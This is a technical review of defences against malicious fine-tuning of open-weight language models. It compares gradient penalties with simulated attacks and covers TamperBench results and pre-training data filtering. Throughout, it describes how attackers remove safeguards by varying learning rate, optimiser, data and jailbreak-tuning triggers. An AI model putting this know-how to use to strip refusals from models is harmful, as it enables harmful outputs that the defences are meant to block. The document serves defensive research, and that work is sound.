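The size of PATCHER's advantage depends on which model judges the answers. In the main results, judged by Qwen3-Max, PATCHER's average rate of harmful answers under the default attack is 59% lower than plain safety training's. With four other judge models, the reduction is only 22% to 27%, mainly because they flagged far fewer harmful answers from the model with plain safety training. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, for example, the rates were 21.6% for plain safety training, 16.9% for PATCHER and 38.2% for Booster.

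A student labelled 650 answers by hand and marked 137 as harmful, close to Qwen3-Max's count of 139. Those are only about a fifth of the sample, whereas Qwen3-Max judged half the answers from the model given plain safety training to be harmful. The sample therefore probably contained few of the answers on which the judges disagree most. PATCHER ranked first under every judge, so its ranking is more certain than the size of its lead.

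### Were Booster and TAR at a disadvantage?

The experimenters searched for good Booster settings before the test, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation for Booster's poor results. After fine-tuning on data that included general instructions, the Booster model answered 14.6% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training and 41.9% for PATCHER. Guessing would give 25%, and a score as far below that as Booster's usually means that a model often fails to give a usable answer. Perhaps none of the settings they tried suited this model, or perhaps the penalty damages models under full-parameter training.

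Booster is also only one form of gradient penalty. The comparison doesn't include Antibody's adaptive weight, an exact Hessian-vector product or a penalty on the squared norm, any of which might behave differently.

TAR's result shows that simulating several attack steps doesn't guarantee protection, but it may also reflect how the experimenters set TAR up. TAR's developers applied it to a chat model that already refused harmful requests. This comparison started from models that didn't refuse them, and the paper describes no safety training before TAR's 250 updates. If there was none, the TAR model may never have learned to refuse reliably, whereas the model given plain safety training had 15,000 updates in which to learn this.

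TAR was never strong on refusals either. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR's developers reported only a marginal benefit for refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the experimenters used the published TAR model, which averaged 73.9%, about three points below plain safety training.

An independent benchmark suggests that tuning explains only part of these failures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked models defended with Booster and TAR, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were.

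With default settings, Booster's average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on Qwen. The published TAR model did 0.12 better in the worst case, but even before any attack it answered only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

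Hossain and colleagues then tuned both defences against a much weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuned Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

This pattern fits a penalty that controls only the beginning of an attack. However, the strong and weak attacks differed in both length and share of harmful data, so length alone may not explain the failure. The defences might also have done better against the strong attack if the researchers had tuned them for it.

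### Is the length of the simulation responsible?

PATCHER and Booster differ in the defender's loss as well as the length of the simulated attack. PATCHER lowers the loss on safe answers at the attacked weights, while Booster limits the drop in the harmful loss. PATCHER's ablation is therefore more informative about length than a comparison of the two methods, because it varies only the number of simulated steps. Fifty steps gave little protection and 300 gave much more, but going beyond 300 added little.

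Extra computation can't explain the improvement. If each simulated attack served the default 1,000 defence updates, going from 50 to 300 steps raised the computation only from 2.05 to 2.3 gradients per update. The experimenters suggest that further steps add little because the defender's data differ from the attacker's, so the simulated attack diverges from the real one. Further steps may also add little because 300 already supplied three quarters of the harmful passes in the test attack. If so, a longer attack would need a longer simulation, which the experimenters could check by repeating the ablation with several attack lengths.

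The image-protection study by Kang and colleagues (October 2026) shows a sharper difference between short and long simulations. They measured protection as the perceptual distance between edits of a protected picture and edits of its unprotected original. An ordinary model scores 0.225, so they considered the protection removed once the score fell to that level. Fidelity measures how closely the model still reproduces unprotected pictures, compared with the original model.

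| Training | Protection before attack | Protection after 20 attack epochs | Protection removed | Fidelity (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated attacks | 0.751 | 0.118 | within 1 epoch | 30.9 |
| Three to five simulated steps | 0.764 | 0.107 | within 1 epoch | 29.8 |
| Epoch-long displacement plus three to five steps | 0.743 | 0.622 | not within 20 epochs | 25.7 |

The short simulation worked no better than no simulation. The long one kept most of the protection, but fidelity on unprotected pictures fell from 30.9 to 25.7 dB, which means their average squared error more than tripled. A second run with the same settings was weaker, retaining 0.495 after 20 epochs and 0.424 after 50. Both are still well above 0.225, so the benefit seems real, though its size is uncertain.

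The researchers also used cosine similarity to measure how well each simulation predicted the direction of the real attack. Cosine similarity is 1 when two displacements point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Simulated attack | After 2 real epochs | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.249 | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Five steps | 0.252 | 0.168 | 0.051 |
| One epoch | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.102 |

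All of these values are far above the 0.0002 or so expected from random directions in a space of 34 million weights. The short simulations predicted the start of the attack best, but their agreement fell fivefold by epoch 50. A gradient penalty uses similarly local information, so its agreement with the attack's direction probably fades in the same way.

The epoch-long simulation predicted the later direction better, though not by much at ten epochs. The simulations differed far more in distance. The short ones had barely left the starting weights, while the long one had covered more than half of the real attack's distance. Distance therefore probably matters more than direction. The long simulation also had the advantage of much more computation, because one epoch contains many more optimisation steps than the three or five taken for a single picture.

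A long simulation wasn't enough by itself. When Kang and colleagues kept the epoch-long simulated attack but dropped the loss term that stops protected pictures from being reconstructed too accurately, the attacker removed the protection by epoch 10. Some of the measured protection may also be damage to the model's edits, which turned into shapeless texture after epoch 20. The score can't distinguish this texture from the intended pattern. The test covered only one attack on one part of the model, and the attack wasn't tuned against the defence.

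None of these studies holds computation fixed and varies only whether training uses a gradient penalty or a simulated attack. PATCHER beat Booster with about a third less training time, so extra training time doesn't explain its lead, but the difference in their loss functions might. The image study compares short with long simulations and includes no gradient penalty. A cleaner experiment would use Booster's loss function with simulated attacks of different lengths and keep the total number of gradient computations the same.

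### Overfitting to the simulated attacker

Even a longer simulation can prepare a model for the wrong attack. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li and colleagues tested four defences against attackers that differed from the expected one. They tested CLAMP; IMMA, which trains an image generator to resist a simulated attacker; MIMA, which extends IMMA to several artists' styles at once; and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues.

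The table shows how far the defended model falls short of an undefended one, in percent, averaged over five artists' styles. Higher is better for the defender. In the last column, the defender also simulated an attacker with the tripled learning rate.

| Defence | Expected learning rate | Tripled | Ten times as high | Tripled, with a matching simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
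| CLAMP | 29.5 | 20.6 | 9.2 | 14.7 |

Simulating the right learning rate didn't restore the protection, and both averages were slightly lower than without the correction. The wrong learning rate therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason the defences failed. Attacks with a higher learning rate may be harder to defend against regardless of what the simulation contains, which would also fit the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues.

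MIMA's average shortfall fell from 20.8% to −5.3% when the attacker used ten times the expected rate, so the defended model was easier to adapt than the undefended one. The condition-number method's average shortfall over four image-recognition tasks also fell, from 16.7% to 7.1%, when the attacker switched from plain gradient descent to Adam.

CLAMP's protection of language models depended on the attacker's data. After the expected attack, three models protected by CLAMP, each with about two billion weights or fewer, gave harmful answers at most 4.8% of the time. When the attacker altered the requests in the training data, the rate rose to between 60% and 82%. The altered data also made undefended models more harmful, but CLAMP lost nearly all of its advantage over them.

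Li and colleagues didn't test a gradient penalty, so these failures don't show that one would generalise better. A penalty also depends on the defender's choice of harmful examples, and Booster did worse than no defence when it had only a handful of them.

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their TAR-trained biology model in 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, and found that its robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and some learning rates that they had not simulated. Qi and colleagues then repeated three attacks from the original evaluation on the published model, running each for 1,000 steps with five random seeds. Changing the seed was enough to make the defence fail in some runs.

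RepNoise, which doesn't simulate an attacker, had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues used its developers' code, data and settings but shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates they tested, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. An attacker can try again, so the worst run matters more to the defender than the average. PATCHER's main results are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points on AdvBench under the default attack. Repeating that attack would probably gain the attacker only a few points, much less than doubling the learning rate would.

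## How should a developer choose between them and test the result?

A gradient penalty is a reasonable choice for a hosted fine-tuning service where the provider sets the learning rate, caps the number of steps and screens the data. For open-weight models, training against a long simulated attack has worked better. But neither approach is strong enough for a developer to rely on when releasing a dangerous model.

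### Five questions and two cases

The choice depends mostly on five questions. The table lists the answers for a hosted service that runs 300 adapter steps per customer and for an open-weight release that an attacker fine-tunes for 5,000 full-parameter steps.

| Question | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the optimiser and learning rate? | The provider | The attacker |
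| How long is a plausible attack? | 300 steps | 5,000 steps or more |
| Will harmless examples dilute the harmful ones? | Usually, if the provider screens uploads | Only if the attacker wants them |
| What compute and memory are available? | One defence run, plus a little per customer | One defence run before release |
| How much utility can the developer give up? | Very little, because customers pay to fine-tune | More, if the model's abilities are dangerous |

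In the hosted case, 300 steps with batches of ten and 10% harmful data make 300 passes over harmful examples. Booster's model still gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time after 1,000 such passes, so this attack is well within the range where the penalty has worked. If every example were harmful, the same 300 steps would make 3,000 passes. Booster's model gave harmful answers 14% to 20% of the time after that many, even when the data also included harmless examples. Screening the uploads therefore matters as much as limiting the steps.

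The learning rate may matter even more. Hossain and colleagues used a weakened attack for tuning, with 64 steps, a batch size of 16 and 2% harmful data, so the model trained on a harmful example only about 20 times. Undefended Qwen3-8B still scored 0.56 out of 1 for harmfulness. Their search covered learning rates up to 10⁻³, a hundred times the rate in Booster's tests. Harmless training may explain part of the score, since it can also weaken refusals. But a provider who lets customers choose the learning rate still gives up much of the advantage of hosting.

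Tuned Booster protected Qwen3-8B well against that attack but protected Llama-3-8B poorly, so a provider has to tune and test the penalty on its own model. The provider should also add a defence during fine-tuning, such as Lisa or Antibody's weighting, because these removed most of the harm that the penalty left.

A defended model may also learn less when honest customers fine-tune it with adapters. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, PATCHER's model solved 29.6% of school mathematics problems after full-parameter fine-tuning, but only 16.6% after LoRA at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128. The decline was worse for Booster. The experimenters suspect that a model trained to be unaffected by small weight changes is also unaffected by small helpful ones. But any model may learn less from LoRA at that learning rate, so a provider should run the same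 fine-tuning on an undefended copy for comparison.

In the open-weight case, 5,000 training steps on purely harmful data in batches of four process 20,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, which is over twelve times as many as in PATCHER's main test. The penalty also loses its main advantage, because Adam cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient.

A one-step look-ahead covers little of this attack, as a comparison of step lengths shows. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the full step for seven billion weights has a length of about 0.84, roughly eight times Booster's simulated step of 0.1. For an adapter with ten million weights, the length is only about 0.03, so Booster's simulated step is about as long as three attack steps. A learning-rate warm-up would shorten the first steps in both cases.

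A developer releasing weights should therefore prefer a long simulated attack. If the attack is shared across many updates, it takes less compute than the standard penalty. The simulation should include several learning rates and optimisers, although matching the attacker's learning rate did not restore CLAMP's protection.

### Designs in between

A developer can also combine the two approaches. For designs that include a long simulation, the gradient counts below assume a 300-step attack shared across 1,000 defence updates.

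| Design | Gradients per update | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty before release, another defence during fine-tuning | 3 or more, plus work per customer | Tested: Antibody, Booster with Lisa |
| Safe-answer loss at displaced weights | 2.3 | Tested: PATCHER |
| Penalty as a first stage, then a long simulation | 3, then 2.3 | Proposal |
| Penalty and safe-answer loss at displaced weights | 4.3 | Proposal |
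| Penalty throughout, with long simulations only as a check | 3.3 | Proposal |

Using the penalty as a first stage might give the simulation a better starting point. But nothing in PATCHER's loss would keep the harmful gradient small afterwards, so the developer should check whether it grows back. The simulated attacker should use AdamW, because plain gradient descent would move too little from a flat starting point to produce an attack worth training against.

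Evaluating the penalty at displaced weights would mean minimising

½f(θ) + ½f(θ + δ) + λ[h(θ + δ) − h(θ + δ − αu)],

where u is now the unit vector along the harmful gradient at the displaced weights θ + δ. The last term is small if the attacker can make little further progress from there. But it is also small if the simulated attack has succeeded and reached a minimum of the harmful loss. The safe-answer loss at θ + δ has to rule this out. CLAMP comes closest to this design, since its penalty includes the harmful gradient at the end of a simulated attack. It also has several other terms, so its results don't isolate the effect of this one.

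In the last design, the developer uses the long attack only for evaluation, running it every thousand updates or so to decide when to stop or which penalty weight to keep. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and TAR in a similar way, but the settings that withstood their weakened attack failed against the full-strength one. The evaluation attack therefore needs to be as strong as the attack the developer expects. The developer should also reserve some attacks for the final test, because the chosen settings may overfit to the attacks used to select them.

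### Telling a flat region from a flat starting point

The most direct check is to fine-tune the defended model on harmful data and record the harmful gradient norm during training. The developer should use the same held-out harmful examples for each measurement, log the harmful loss as well, and repeat the run on an undefended model.

| Harmful gradient | Harmful loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
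| Short at first, then grows | Falls as the gradient grows | The penalty controls only the start |
| Stays short | Stays high | The model is on a plateau, which a longer run or higher learning rate may cross |
| Short from the start | Low from the start | The penalty has moved the model towards harmful answers |
| Long throughout | Stays high | The steps overshoot, or other examples cancel their effect |

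A developer should record the loss on safe answers in the same log. When an attacker trained PATCHER's model with a DPO loss, the probability of its refusals fell sharply after 500 steps. A test as short as PATCHER's 300-step simulation would have ended before this drop.

The developer can also save the weights during the attack and compare their total movement with the simulated step. A falling cosine similarity, as in the image-protection study, means the simulation no longer predicts the direction of the attack. The defence may still work, because protection can extend to directions the defender never simulated. The drop in similarity is a much stronger warning if the harmful loss starts to fall at the same time.

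Next, the developer should vary the attack. The average attack success rate against PATCHER, which simulates attacks with AdamW, more than doubled when the attacker used RMSProp instead, but fell to 4.0% with Muon, a newer optimiser. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues found that adding two other optimisers to the search produced no stronger attack than AdamW. AdamW is therefore a sensible default for measuring an undefended model, but a defence trained against AdamW needs tests with other optimisers.

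Testing only extreme settings can miss the worst case. PATCHER's model was more harmful after attacks at five times the default learning rate than at ten times, and with a batch size of eight than with four or 16. The attack data should also vary in source and amount. When Hossain and colleagues gave their LoRA attack 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, the best score on the undefended Llama model rose from about 0.63 to 0.7.

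The scoring rule also needs checking. In PATCHER's experiments, counting answers that contained prohibited content but didn't fully meet the request raised the method's average from 20.9% to 36.7% and that of plain safety training from 51.1% to 63.8%.

Finally, the developer should measure general ability before and after the attack, and accuracy after harmless fine-tuning, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the same data without the defence. Hossain and colleagues found that a defence called CTRL ruined general ability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixture.

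### What TamperBench standardises

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they report. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside teams break the best defences within several hundred. Their benchmark, TamperBench, standardises the attacks, the search for good attack settings and the scoring.

The benchmark has nine attacks. Four fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless text, with either full-parameter training or LoRA, and a fifth uses harmful text in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular trigger or framing. The ninth changes the numerical representation of the prompt without changing the weights. The benchmark runs each of the eight fine-tuning attacks 40 times, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and between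 16 and 1,024 steps. It also varies the learning-rate schedule, the chat format and, for LoRA, the rank.

The benchmark's 10% limit on lost general knowledge also matters. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%, so it would have been of little use to an attacker.

Across 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack on each model scored above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21, so a developer who tests only ordinary harmful fine-tuning may underestimate the risk.

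Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three eight-billion-weight models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, three other defences had as little effect as Booster. Two defences cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet malicious attacks on those models still scored at least 0.70 on average. A coding error probably doesn't explain Booster's failure, because the same code lowered the score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03.

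Some defences were partly effective. After malicious attacks, the published TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, though it had lost much of its general ability. The published CRL model, trained to keep harmful and harmless text apart in its internal representations, held up better than the undefended model against harmless fine-tuning, scoring 0.26 afterwards compared with 0.35 (lower is better).

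A good result on TamperBench wouldn't establish resistance to a 5,000-step attack, because its runs stop at 1,024 steps. The published comparison doesn't include PATCHER or Antibody.

### A predictor that needs no attack

Attack sweeps take a lot of compute, so a quick score would help a developer compare many candidate models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for unlearned models, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap. It measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the unwanted text and spared those that matter for everything else.

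Each weight W in a linear layer multiplies the activation of one input channel. If the typical size of that activation is a on the text to forget and b on the text to retain, the weight's importance is

F = |W|·a/b for the text to forget, and R = |W|·b/a for the text to retain.

With D as the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where each cosine similarity runs over all the weights in the selected layers.

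The gradient of a weight is proportional to the activation of its input channel. If an attacker fine-tunes only on ordinary text, the weights of channels that are barely active on that text receive almost no gradient, so changes to those weights survive. Chen and colleagues caution that this argument is local and first-order, and that it weakens if the attacker also has the forgotten data, which activates those channels. A gradient penalty has a similar limitation.

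They tested the score on 30 unlearned Llama models with one or three billion weights, using a one-epoch attack that included the forgotten data. Models with higher scores tended to relearn less. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with only −0.36 for the distance the weights had moved. When they left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the score's correlation was still −0.74. Computing the score took 25 seconds for a one-billion-weight model, compared with about 30 minutes for their shortest attack.

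The distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much unwanted knowledge has been removed. In one test, random noise moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model almost as far as the unlearning method did, but removed hardly any of that knowledge. The alignment score was 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for the unlearning method.

However, the score is much better at separating selective changes from diffuse ones than at ranking methods that change most weights a little. In the averages for both model sizes, its ranking of four such methods was almost the reverse of their resistance to relearning. Models trained with RMU had the highest score and relearned the most, while those trained with NPO had the lowest or joint-lowest score and relearned the least. Booster, Antibody and PATCHER also make diffuse changes, and they protect refusals rather than remove knowledge, so the score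 can't yet help a developer choose between a gradient penalty and a simulated attack.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Resistance to fine-tuning does not remove a model's knowledge. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got defended models to produce harmful answers without any further training.

A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead remove dangerous material from the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. In one version, for the final phase of training, a small classifier restored flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss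 of unrelated ability.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered-out knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those defences. All the fine-tuning attacks used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a sweep of learning rates might find a faster attack.

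Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues combined such prompts with fine-tuning, every defence they tested failed. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. Filtering therefore complements defences like Booster and PATCHER. If an attacker trains away a filtered model's refusals, the model will comply with harmful requests but still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

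O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to find it harder to get good training data than to run more steps. Even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make.
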